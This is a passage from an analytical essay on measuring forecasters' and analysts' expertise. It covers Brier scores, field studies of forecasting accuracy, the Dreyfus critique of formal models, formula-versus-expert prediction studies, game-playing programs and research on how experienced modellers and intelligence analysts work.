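| Always 90% | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 | (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.33 |
| Always 60% | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 5 = 0.24 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% for those that happened, 20% for the others | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.04 |

The analyst who always says 90 per cent sounds the most knowledgeable but scores worse than the one who always says 50 per cent. An analyst also cannot improve her expected score by exaggerating. If an event's true probability is *p* and she forecasts *q*, her expected penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

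The score also equals uncertainty minus discrimination plus calibration error. Uncertainty depends on how often the events happen, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Discrimination is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The 60 per cent analyst has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so her score is 0.24. The 90 per cent analyst also has no discrimination, and her calibration error of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 brings her score to 0.33. The fourth analyst is slightly too cautious, but her perfect discrimination makes her by far the most useful to a client.

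Luck can hide these differences in a short record. Suppose each event has a 60 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others. Over five events, an analyst who always says 90 per cent will beat one who always says 60 per cent if at least four happen, which has a probability of about a third. Over 50 events, the first analyst needs at least 38 to happen, and the probability falls to about 1 per cent.

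Scores from different sets of events are also hard to compare. A forecaster who gives the long-run chance of rain every day scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. Dividing other forecasters' scores by this one doesn't solve the problem, because it also changes how heavily errors are punished. MacKay (2025) concludes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments.

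*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) shows how to make comparisons within a tournament fairer by scoring each forecast against the crowd's median forecast at the time. If the crowd says 50 per cent, an analyst says 70 per cent and the event happens, her penalty is 0.09 against the crowd's 0.25. This accounts for the difficulty of the questions, but it requires a crowd answering the same questions, which few clients have.

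The Brier score treats a missed disaster and a false alarm of the same size as equally bad, which clients seldom do. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, remark that a forecaster whose only mistake was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim. They add that events that nearly happened are also a problem. Someone who gave a high probability to a naval clash gets a poor score if it doesn't happen, even if the ships came within moments of firing.

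Prizes can distort forecasts. MacKay, whose university mathematics department holds football forecasting tournaments, warns that if only the winner gets a prize, people in second or third place will start making forecasts bolder than their actual beliefs. An employer who pays a bonus above a certain score gives analysts the same incentive. Analysts who choose their own questions can also improve their scores by forecasting only what is nearly certain.

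### What the records show

Weather forecasters have the best-known record. When they gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained 90 per cent of the time. They forecast every day, use cues such as air pressure and wind, and find out within about a day whether they were right.

Political experts did much worse in a study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran for almost 20 years. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that he asked each participant to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. The experts did better than undergraduates, but more experience did not make them more accurate, and their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

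Canadian intelligence analysts did far better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in the internal versions of their reports, and outside specialists determined what had happened. In 94 per cent of cases, the outcome was the one the analyst had rated more likely.

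The analysts' mean Brier score was 0.074 (0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error). Someone who gave every event the overall average probability would have scored 0.240. The analysts were mostly underconfident, especially on difficult and important questions, which Mandel and Barnes attribute to a professional habit of caution.

The researchers also compared senior with junior analysts, so their study is one of the few to test Stuart's axiom on analysts' real work. In random pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts gave the event that happened a higher probability about 95 per cent of the time and juniors about 91 per cent, with ties counting as half. Juniors therefore put nearly twice as many pairs in the wrong order. Seniority made no clear difference to underconfidence.

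This is good evidence that experienced analysts in that office forecast better, but weaker evidence that experience was the reason:

- The two groups did not answer the same questions, and seniors may have had topics that suited them.
- Managers reviewed every forecast and colleagues often commented, so a forecast was partly the work of the office.
- Poor forecasters may have left before they became senior.
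- Barnes classified the analysts himself, usually counting those with more than four years in the unit as senior. Years in a job are not a stage, and the researchers did not examine how the analysts thought.

Leaving out vague forecasts could also have made the results look better. Mandel and Barnes excluded about a sixth of the straightforward predictions because words such as "could" were too imprecise to turn into numbers, and about a fifth of the rest because the outcome was unclear. Counting the vague ones as 50 per cent raised the Brier score only to 0.097, and giving partial credit for unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090, both of which are still good scores. But they did not score the 40 per cent of judgements that explained events or depended on something else happening, and clients may rely on those just as much.

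Tetlock and Mellers replied that the Canadian results were hard to compare with Tetlock's. His experts often looked five years ahead or more and answered anonymously, while 96 per cent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year and the analysts had to defend them to their managers. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a penalty of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. Specialists had rated the difficulty of the questions, but only after the events, when outcomes tend to look more obvious than they were. These objections explain much of the gap between the two studies. They do little to weaken the comparison between senior and junior analysts, since both groups worked under the same conditions.

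*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports on a later forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Individuals' skill was surprisingly consistent. The main predictors of accuracy included cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in teams that shared information. Political knowledge usually grows with experience, but the others may not.

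The largest study of security officials found widespread overconfidence. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgements about world affairs. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Of these participants, 96 per cent would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement.

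The officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys, so their careers had not corrected the problem. Two minutes of training reduced overconfidence significantly. Nobody moves from one stage to the next in two minutes, so a person's forecasts can improve while their way of seeing the subject stays the same, which makes it hard to infer accuracy from a stage.

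### Do artificial tasks test real skill?

Many experiments had found human judgement to be poor by 1981, when Stuart Dreyfus argued that they did not test real skill. He accepted that people are bad intuitive statisticians in artificial tasks. In a typical experiment, people guessed coin tosses or drew poker chips from a bag, where each outcome is independent and the odds never change. Experience teaches people to look for patterns in events that influence one another and change over time, so Dreyfus thought the poor results might come from applying a real skill to tasks it did not suit.

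He made two further objections to studies of professionals in the field. One was that researchers often ask for judgements that aren't part of the job. He cited an experiment in which stock analysts had to give precise probabilities for share prices 14 days ahead. The other was that some professionals, including cost estimators and military intelligence officers, may have reasons not to give their most accurate prediction. He thought neither problem affected weather forecasting much, and weather forecasters did well.

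His objection to the stock experiment was reasonable, and other researchers took it up. Yates, McDaniel and Brown acknowledged that two weeks is apparently much shorter than forecasters' usual horizon, that share prices may be especially hard to predict, and that people might do better with company earnings. But they also had to explain an earlier finding that naive forecasters sometimes outperform sophisticated ones. An unfamiliar task could explain why experts lose their advantage, but it less easily explains why they do worse than beginners.

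The objection also applies to the survey of NATO officials, who spent less effort on the questions than they would on a real decision. According to the paper, the survey measured first impressions. Still, the officials showed similar biases whether they answered in numbers or in the words that US intelligence agencies recommend, so unfamiliarity with percentages probably didn't cause the biases. A Dreyfus supporter could fairly reply that first impressions are reliable only in familiar situations, and that questions about global defence spending are not familiar in that sense. But the same is true of many of the questions that clients bring to analysts.

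Stuart's objections mostly don't apply to the Canadian study, because the researchers scored forecasts that analysts had made as part of their normal work. On that evidence, he was right that laboratory results can make professionals look worse than they are. The analysts' extra caution on important questions also fits his point about incentives, since an analyst who sounds too sure and turns out wrong may face worse consequences than one who hedges.

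But his reply also weakens his own argument. He wrote that there was "no solid evidence" about the quality of real-world decisions under uncertainty. If so, there was no solid evidence that experience improves such decisions either, and he had only his axiom to support that claim. For analysts who make many checkable forecasts, records of their accuracy can now replace the axiom. But Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy. They also found that forecasts lose much of their accuracy when readers have to guess what a word such as "likely" means, so even a reliable analyst can give a client unreliable advice.

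## Whether formal models and computers can pass the lower stages

In 1981, Stuart Dreyfus argued that mathematical models of business problems, the tools of his own profession, can at best match a competent performer, however much computing power they use. He supported this with the axiom that experience produces better managers. If he was right, a client should trust a proven expert's judgement over any model, including one the expert helped to build.

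### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises:

1. Most business problems are unstructured, so nobody can list all the relevant facts, permitted actions and goals.
2. A formal model breaks a situation into separate elements and recombines them with rules.
3. Beginners understand situations in this way too.
4. With enough experience and talent, people replace this understanding with a better one and see whole situations as similar to earlier ones.
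5. Experts can't put the better understanding into words, so a modeller can't copy it.

Dreyfus concluded that a talented expert can outperform any model of an unstructured problem, even a routine problem such as deciding when to replace a machine. He still approved of using models for routine decisions because they free people for more important work.

Many of Dreyfus's colleagues agreed that models simplify, but thought that mathematics and computing power more than made up for it. Dreyfus replied that a model represents a beginner's understanding, not a simplified version of an expert's. He assigned each model a stage according to its contents.

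| What the model contains | Highest stage it can match |
|---|---|
| Only facts that anyone can measure | Novice |
| As many facts and experience-based judgements as possible | Advanced beginner |
| Facts and judgements selected to suit one view of the problem | Competent |

His imaginary marketing managers follow the same pattern. The novice calculates sales from demographic data, as the simplest model does, and the advanced beginner computes a score for each possible product, as a larger model does.

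He also described what is lost when an expert helps build a model. The management researcher Henry Mintzberg had observed that executives prefer current, concrete information, even gossip and hearsay, while models use summary statistics from routine reports. An expert may feel sure that a price cut will start a price war without having any rule that predicts it. The modeller then has to invent a rule that fits some of the expert's predictions and hope it fits the rest.

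He argued that good companies manage without such models, citing a McKinsey study of 37 companies often considered well run. The companies shared eight attributes, none of which depended on management science. This evidence is weak because badly run companies may have used the models just as much, and the models may have helped both groups.

### What a decision tree leaves out

Dreyfus treated decision analysis separately because a decision tree starts from the present situation, which the manager doesn't have to reduce to a list of facts. She must still supply probabilities, which he thought experience does not teach. He had learned not to trust BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, but could not say what fraction of his trips had gone badly. Keeping records might remedy this, since a passenger who noted every trip for a few months would know the fraction.

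His stronger objection was that the later branches of the tree require the manager to decide today what she would do in a future described in a few words. An experienced driver can react well to almost anything on the road, but can't accurately say how he would react from a written list of speed, visibility and road condition. In 1975, Rex Brown, an experienced decision analyst, had already called the handling of later choices a critical bottleneck.

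The tree for the product launch in the first section assumes that the manager will launch if the trial shows strong demand. But during the trial a rival might release a similar product, or she might learn that customers want something different. Brown pointed out that a formal analysis can undervalue buying information because the delay may itself be useful, so the trial could be worth more than the calculated $3 million. This is a good reason to treat the figure with caution, but a manager who relies on intuition doesn't know what will happen during the trial either.

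In an essay on private decisions, Brown (2012) began by saying that most people make poor decisions. He had spent a long career trying to fulfil the promise of decision analysis and had significantly changed his view of where it is useful, but he did not conclude that people should go back to unaided intuition.

### Howard's defence

Dreyfus wrote his report partly in reply to Ronald Howard, whom INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026) calls a founder of decision analysis. Howard considered decision analysis the most effective decision method yet produced. In *An Assessment of Decision Analysis* (1980), he sorted criticisms of it into three levels. Some critics doubted that it improves real decisions. Others thought that taking a problem apart and reassembling it could distort it or suppress "soft" considerations. Still others accepted that the method works but feared that it could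 make decisions based on bad values look legitimate. Dreyfus's criticism belongs mainly to the second level.

Howard relied partly on laboratory evidence that people judge uncertain events badly. He joked that executives could be expected to decide well unaided only if wearing a business suit worked a "magical change" in them. Dreyfus replied that the change does happen, but very gradually, after several dozen suits have worn out. Neither had records of how executives' decisions turned out, so both relied on assumptions about experience.

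Howard and Dreyfus were closer than their exchange suggests. Howard opened his paper with the sentence "Making decisions is what you do when you don't know what to do." Dreyfus also recommended models for new kinds of problems, where nobody has relevant experience. He suggested either building one large model and removing the factors that make little difference, or building several small models from different perspectives. He warned that the large model's single answer would comfort only someone who ignored how poor the understanding behind it was.

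He rejected models for an experienced manager torn between two options. Tossing a coin would be more rational, he wrote, because it is as reliable as a model and cheaper. But analysis can show such a manager an option she had not considered. In the launch example, suppose she can't choose between launching now, with an expected value of $1.6 million, and dropping the product, with an expected value of zero. A coin toss would give her $0.8 million on average. If she drew the tree, she might notice that a trial is worth $3 million.

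The most serious difficulty is how a manager would know when she is experienced enough to ignore a model. Dreyfus admitted that this point is "never clear" and left the judgment to her "intuitive sense of self-assurance". But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as the young Daniel Kahneman found when he assessed officer candidates. Under Dreyfus's rule, an overconfident manager would reject the model when she most needed it.

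Howard had another defence, which weakens the comparison between models and beginners. His 1988 article *Decision Analysis* distinguished how people make decisions from how they should make them. On this view, a decision tree doesn't have to resemble an expert's thinking. It shows which choice follows from the manager's beliefs and values, just as long division gives the right answer without describing how a shopkeeper estimates a bill. Dreyfus could still object that the beliefs put into the tree are worse than the ones the manager acts on.

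### Formulas against human judges

Researchers had been comparing formulas with experienced people for decades before this dispute. The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl found for *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) was a 1928 study by the sociologist Burgess of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. For each man, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

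Burgess gave every factor equal weight, as Dreyfus said an advanced beginner does. In a study published in 1941, Wittman used a similar method to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The method scored 30 items, some of them subjective judgements about a patient's character. It was right for about 81 per cent of the 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff were right for about 45 per cent. The psychiatric staff probably had an advantage, because the hospital's own therapy staff judged the outcomes.

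In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies. The formula was at least as accurate as the human judges in all but one, and a later check of that study's statistics changed the result to a tie. William Grove and his colleagues later collected 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to job training and company bankruptcy. They counted a difference as meaningful if it was about as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent accuracy. By this standard, the formula was better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the human judges were better in eight.

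The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so they did not reveal a type of work in which people regularly outperform formulas. The judges always had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. Their experience made little or no difference to how they compared with it. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of the results, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent.

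These results are strong evidence against Dreyfus's inference from how a model works to how well it performs. Burgess's count treats parole as a beginner would, but it is unaffected by fatigue, never omits a factor and gives the same prisoner the same score every time. The results also count against his axiom, at least for the kinds of judgement the researchers tested. They do not show that experts think by rules, because researchers can choose a formula's factors and weights by studying past outcomes, without knowing how an expert thinks.

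Experts' own opinions can also make a good formula. Grove and Meehl argued that a formula built from the pooled judgements of a clinic's staff would almost certainly do as well as the staff, and probably better. This seems odd, but a small calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose an analyst rates how well many products will sell. Part of each rating follows a consistent rule, and that part alone has a correlation of 0.5 with sales. The rest consists of departures from the rule, which are three-quarters as variable as the rule's part and unrelated to it. If the departures have a correlation of *k* with sales, the complete ratings have a correlation of

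(0.5 + 0.75*k*) / √(1 + 0.75²) = 0.4 + 0.6*k*

If the departures come only from moods and distractions, *k* is 0 and the analyst's ratings score 0.4, worse than her own rule. If they contain real insight and *k* is 0.4, her ratings score 0.64. She beats the rule only when *k* is above about 0.17. The dispute between Dreyfus and the formula researchers is largely about this number. He assumed that what a formula leaves out is the best part of an expert's judgement, while most of the studies suggest that much of it is noise.

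Overriding a formula sometimes clearly shows insight. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a particular evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Dreyfus was right that no list of factors can include everything that might matter. But people who are allowed to override a formula also tend to do so when they have no such decisive information.

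Dreyfus had a fair reply to these studies. In most of them, judges predicted the same kind of outcome for many people from similar information, and the researchers could check the results. Choosing a new strategy for a company is different, and formulas have no comparable record there. However, parole didn't look like a structured problem either until Burgess wrote down 21 factors. Whether a problem is structured depends partly on whether someone has collected enough similar cases and recorded how they turned out. Some business problems that were unstructured in 1981, such as predicting which customers will stop buying, are now easy to turn into a formula.

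An organisation that uses both a formula and expert judgement still has to choose between them when they disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school must either admit or reject the applicant. Dreyfus's rule was that no expert should accept a model's conclusion that contradicts their intuition. Grove and Meehl would ask which method has been right more often. Their way is better for a client, because someone can check the answer by counting.

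### How far expert systems climbed

Unlike formulas of this kind, expert systems depended on how experts think, because their rules came from specialists. In *Mind over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers predicted that wherever people understand situations as wholes, no system built from such rules would consistently match experienced experts, including those who supplied the rules. They thought such a program could be competent but never expert, because specialists who are asked for their rules recall the ones they learned as students.

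MYCIN, a program for choosing antibiotics, is a difficult case for this prediction. For *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu and colleagues asked eight outside specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them that a computer had chosen some. The specialists found 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Ten patients are too few to show that MYCIN was better, and the specialists judged prescriptions, not whether patients recovered. But the result suggests that explicit rules can equal good doctors on a narrow task.

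The brothers treated some successful programs as exceptions. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which parts a customer's order needed and how to fit them together. XCON did this well and saved the company a great deal of money. The brothers replied that the human staff also worked from rules, because the parts combined in too many ways for anyone to develop an intuition. This is reasonable, but it makes their prediction harder to test, since they can say that any field where a program succeeds never involved intuition.

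Many companies bought expert systems in the mid-1980s, but the market shrank sharply within a few years. The programs were expensive to update, and they could fail badly on cases their rules did not cover. MYCIN never went into routine use, partly because doctors would have had to type in each patient's details and nobody knew who would be responsible for its mistakes. The brothers were therefore right to doubt the industry's promises, and right that gathering rules from experts has limits. But cost and inconvenience explain much of the decline, so the decline is weak evidence that rules can't get past the competent stage. Rule-based programs still do routine work such as calculating tax and warning pharmacists about dangerous combinations of drugs, which is close to the use Stuart recommended for models.

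### Chess and poker

According to *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025), Hubert Dreyfus stated in his 1965 report that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, as they are in chess. In the common story, he claimed that computers would never play good chess and then lost to one. He did lose to a program called MacHACK in 1967, but he never wrote that no computer could beat a ten-year-old. He wrote, correctly, that one early program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.

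After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Hubert said on television that he had accepted from the beginning that this could happen. Martin and Williams consider this claim only partly fair, because his 1965 report also listed chess among "uncomputable" games. They reconstruct his reasoning as a process of elimination. A computer could win by examining every possible game, but the mathematician Claude Shannon had estimated that there are at least 10^120 of them. It could use a mathematical shortcut, but nobody knew of one. Or it could use rules of thumb to ignore pointless moves, but Hubert thought that experts could never state those rules.

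The matchstick game nim has a shortcut of the second kind. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can play perfectly by writing the number in each row in binary and leaving an even number of 1s in every column. If the rows contain 1, 3 and 5 matches (001, 011 and 101), the player should take three from the last row, which leaves 1, 3 and 2 (001, 011 and 010), with no 1s in the first column and two in each of the others. A machine at the 1951 Festival of Britain played this way, without looking ahead and without anything like human intuition.

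Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions and used rules to concentrate on the promising ones. It also had a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. If a position had occurred before, the program gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen and had led to wins. Martin and Williams think Hubert's elimination left out this possibility, because the computer used what experts had done rather than what they could say about it.

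They probably give the database too much credit for the victory. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are roughly 30^6, or 729 million, possible sequences of three moves by each side, a thousand times the number of stored games. Grandmasters choose from a small number of sensible openings, so the database was useful early on. Later in a game, Deep Blue would usually face positions that nobody had played and have to rely on its search.

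Deep Blue does not refute the 1981 argument. In that report, sixteen years before the match, Stuart wrote that computers already played chess quite well by brute force, which they could do because numbers can describe every chess position completely, including future ones. He warned against drawing conclusions from chess about business, where nobody can describe the future so fully. His exception for chess is fair. The match is stronger evidence against Hubert's doubts about rules of thumb, since Deep Blue's programmers supplied rules that were good enough to win.

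Poker is a harder case for Stuart because he proposed it himself. In 1981 he wrote that it would be interesting to compare professional gamblers with formal models in a repeatable, unstructured game as psychologically rich as poker. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a very similar test in January 2017. Their program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals and won by a large margin. It worked out its strategy from the rules and did not copy human players. A defender could say that poker turned out to be structured after all, because its rules and permitted bets are explicit. But Stuart had used the game as an example of the kind of decision that experience improves, and the professionals had plenty of experience. At least in poker, a program can play as well as an expert without thinking like one.

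### Systems that learn from examples

Of the premises, the one about copying fails most clearly for newer computer systems. Stuart assumed that a modeller has to get an expert's knowledge from what the expert can say. But a neural network, a program whose many connections are adjusted as it processes examples, can learn from what experts did. For example, a network that learns from thousands of labelled X-rays doesn't need a radiologist to describe what a tumour looks like.

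In the 1981 report, Dreyfus already accepted that a machine could recognise things by their similarity to an example. To show that recognition does not require analysis, he described optical devices that recognised fingerprints almost instantly by comparing the light pattern from a whole print with a stored one, without listing its features. The limits in his argument apply to models that an analyst builds from separate facts and stated rules, not to machines as such.

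The argument doesn't clearly cover neural networks, even though a computer runs them by following exact arithmetical rules. Those rules relate numbers inside the network, most of which don't stand for facts that a manager would recognise, such as market share. Nobody chose in advance which features matter, and Dreyfus thought that choosing them was the step an expert could not do well on request.

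In their 1988 *Daedalus* essay, the brothers welcomed neural networks as possible support for the view that people can act intelligently without having a theory of the world in their heads. But they argued that to treat new cases correctly, a network has to sort them into the same kinds that people would, and its training examples fit many possible ways of sorting. They suspected that a network might need something like human needs, emotions and a human body before it would reliably sort cases as people do.

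For example, a retailer might train a network on past launches to predict which products will fail. Suppose one supplier's deliveries were late for a year, so its products sold badly. The network might learn to predict failure for anything from that supplier, and be right on all the old records. When the supplier hires a better haulier, the predictions will be wrong. An experienced buyer who knew about the late deliveries would never have thought the products were bad.

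This is still a problem, but the brothers' doubts about machines that lack human needs and bodies now look too strong. Language models have no bodies and learned mainly from text, yet they sort most everyday cases much as people do, probably because people wrote the text and their ways of grouping things are already in it. Martin and Williams make a similar point when they compare ChatGPT to Deep Blue's database. They see both as using the recorded results of human intelligence, and they argue that Hubert would have had to revise his critique to allow for this. They also found ChatGPT weak at deductive logic, which is no longer true of the best systems.

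Their comparison has two limits. First, Deep Blue looked up moves that people had played in the same position, while a language model answers questions that nobody has asked before. Second, some learned systems don't need human examples. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs.

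AlphaZero could do this because a computer can play millions of games of chess, each with a known result. An analyst's subject rarely allows that. A company can't launch the same product a million times, and there may be only a handful of similar launches to learn from. A learned system also needs regular cues and useful feedback, just as a person does, so it can't find a lasting pattern in share prices if there is none.

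The 1981 argument holds up mostly in its point about information. The executives Mintzberg studied preferred gossip and phone calls to routine reports, and much of what they knew never reached a file. A learned system that reads a company's emails and meeting notes has far more of this material than any model Dreyfus had in mind. But if the sales director mentioned over lunch that the biggest customer was unhappy, and nobody wrote it down, a manager who heard it will make a better forecast than a system that has no record of it.

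## Judging human analysts by stage

Clients often have to choose an analyst before they have any results to go on. An assessor can rate an analyst's stage from a questionnaire or a few days of observation, but the rating is a good substitute for results only if experienced analysts differ from beginners in the ways the model describes and the assessor can detect those differences. Most of the evidence on both points comes from small studies, and none of the researchers who studied analysts at work sorted them into the five stages.

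### What experienced modellers do

Willemain (1995), in *Model Formulation*, recorded twelve skilled operations researchers thinking aloud as they started on four invented but realistic problems. Four of the analysts tackled all four problems and the other eight tackled one each, for a total of 24 one-hour sessions. He then labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic, such as understanding the client's situation, building the model's structure, or assessing whether the model was good.

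The analysts' task was to build a model, but about 40 per cent of what they said was about something other than its structure. They changed topic about once a minute, most often alternating between structure and assessment. An analyst would propose part of a model, criticise it and revise it.

Powell and Willemain (2007) tried the same method on 28 business students. Each student did two half-hour exercises in each of two sessions about ten weeks apart. One was about whether the Red Cross should pay blood donors, and another was about whether Boeing should build a larger airliner or a faster one. *Conceptual modelling and the project process in real simulation projects*, a survey of people who build computer simulations, uses the figures from both studies to compare how often the two groups changed topic.

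| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 24 of 60 minutes | 112 of 30 minutes |
| Changes of topic | 1,195 | 883 |
| Average time before changing topic | 71 seconds | 203 seconds |
| Most common alternation | Structure and assessment | Structure and the problem description |

The average is the total time divided by the number of changes, counting the end of each exercise as a change. For the experts, that is 1,440 minutes divided by 1,219. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, because students with half an hour must spend a larger share of their time understanding the problem.

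The students also had habits that the researchers considered bad practice. They relied too much on whatever numbers they had, took shortcuts to an answer, made little use of abstract variables, did not track their progress, and brainstormed when they should have worked methodically. Some did calculations on any data in the problem, even when the result was nonsense. In *Teaching Novices to Model* (OR/MS Today, 2006), the same two researchers added that novices often settle early on one approach and follow it uncritically, while experts think of several.

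These findings partly fit the five-stage model. A student who can't tell which figures matter resembles an advanced beginner, who gives everything equal weight. A student who sticks to an early choice resembles the competent performer who keeps to a plan when a different one would work better. But the model puts these habits at different stages, and the researchers found both in the same group of students.

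Two findings fit the model less well. According to the model, beginners depend on abstract rules and experts move towards concrete cases, but in this study the experts were the ones who used abstract variables. The experts also deliberated a great deal, although the 2021 version of the model allows for that when a problem is new.

The experts gave fairly little weight to technical skill. For *Insights on Modeling from a Dozen Experts* (1994), Willemain asked them what makes an effective modeller. About 43 per cent of the qualities they listed were mental traits such as creativity, and another 26 per cent were non-technical skills such as communication and time management.

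It isn't clear how well a course can teach students to behave like experts. Four of the 28 students took Powell's course on the art of modelling between the two sessions and afterwards behaved slightly more like the experts, but four people are too few to show that the course caused the change.

### How experts set up a problem

Orlikowski and Dhar (1986) used textbook problems in *Imposing Structure on Linear Programming Problems*, so they could check their participants' answers. Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when an analyst can write every cost and limit as a simple sum. Two experts (a professor and a graduate student) and three novices who had passed at least one course each set up five problems. None of the novices' 15 attempts was correct.

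In one problem, an airline buys jet fuel for four airports from three oil companies. The table gives the price per gallon, the gallons each airport needs and the gallons each company can supply.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Gallons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport 1 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 110,000 |
| Airport 2 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 220,000 |
| Airport 3 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 330,000 |
| Airport 4 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 440,000 |
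| Gallons available | 275,000 | 555,000 | 660,000 | |

An expert recognised this as a "classic transportation problem", in which goods go from several sources to several destinations. He let *X*ᵢⱼ be the gallons that company *i* sells to airport *j*, and *c*ᵢⱼ the price per gallon. The problem is then to minimise Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*X*ᵢⱼ, with no company selling more than it has and every airport getting what it needs. The same formulation would work for 40 airports.

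The novices tried to handle the parts one at a time. One wanted to start with a single airport, meet its needs, and then look for the next lowest price. An analyst who goes through the airports in order, always buying the cheapest fuel left, spends 8.58 million in the problem's price units, while the cheapest plan costs 8.525 million. The plans differ because company A's fuel saves 1 per gallon over company B's at airport 2 but 2 per gallon at airport 4, and A can't fully supply both. The extra cost is under 1 per cent here, but someone who works this way can't tell how large it is.

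The experts' quick recognition of a problem type fits the model well, since the model describes people who see a whole situation as similar to earlier ones. But the types they recognized were abstract. A novice called a problem about advertising budgets "an advertising problem", while an expert called it a blending problem, like mixing ingredients. The experts also checked that their units matched, for example that dollars per person multiplied by people gives dollars. The model assigns this sort of rule to novices, because anyone can apply it without experience of the field, yet only the experts used it.

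Orlikowski and Dhar studied two experts and three novices, so they could not say how common these habits are. The problems they used also had correct answers, which clients' problems rarely have.

### What experienced intelligence analysts say they do

Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, interviewed six experienced analysts from the UK Ministry of Defence, in fields such as cyber threats and terrorist groups. Each described one memorable task from start to finish. They described picking up cues from the customer, the subject or an unexpected change, and using intuition to form a first account of the situation. They then questioned that account, looked for missing information and had colleagues argue against it. Four of the six mentioned working out the "right" question to answer.

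This sounds like the 2021 version of the model, in which an expert sees the situation intuitively and then tests that view. However, the interviewer spoke to no beginners, so we don't know whether they would describe their work differently. The analysts were also describing a task they found memorable, which may have involved more insight than an ordinary one. The researchers sorted the answers under headings from an existing account of how analysts think, which already included recognition and intuition.

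The US Air Force took a different approach when it had to train hundreds of new analysts after the attacks of September 2001. *Defining Expertise and Developing Training for All-Source Intelligence Analysts* (Alexander, Doyal and colleagues, 2013) describes how senior staff at the Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center listed what an analyst needs to do the job unaided 95 per cent of the time. The list had about 110 items of knowledge and skill, such as adapting a report to its readers, and more than 100 useful experiences, such as writing an item for the President's daily briefing. Analysts rated their own proficiency in surveys with 141 responses, and senior staff used the results to identify 55 gaps in training.

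A supervisor can see from a list like this that someone writes well but assesses sources badly, which is more useful for training than placing them in a single stage. But the ratings come from the analysts themselves, and Alexander and colleagues do not report comparing them with the quality of the analysts' assessments.

The list also shrank when the Air Force turned it into training software, because the designers removed several skills in dealing with people, such as giving and taking constructive criticism. They agreed that these skills were critical to the job and that training neglected them, but thought it would cost too much to simulate a realistic person. Rating schemes could likewise leave out important skills because they are expensive to measure.

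### Asking analysts to rate themselves

Germanakos, Lekkas and colleagues (2021), in *Proposing a Perceived Expertise Tool in Business Data Analytics*, based a questionnaire directly on the five stages so that software could adapt its charts and guidance to each user's level. Analysts rate ten statements, two for each stage, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One novice statement is about strictly following taught rules, and one expert statement is "I trust my intuition during data analysis".

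A total of 10 to 18 indicates a novice, 19 to 26 an advanced beginner, 27 to 34 a competent analyst, 35 to 42 a proficient one, and 43 to 50 an expert. This scoring is flawed because agreeing with a statement adds points even when the statement describes a beginner, and the researchers mention no adjustment for this. Three imaginary analysts show the effect.

| Answers | Score | Stage |
|---|---|---|
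| Strongly agrees with all ten statements, including strict rule-following | 50 | Expert |
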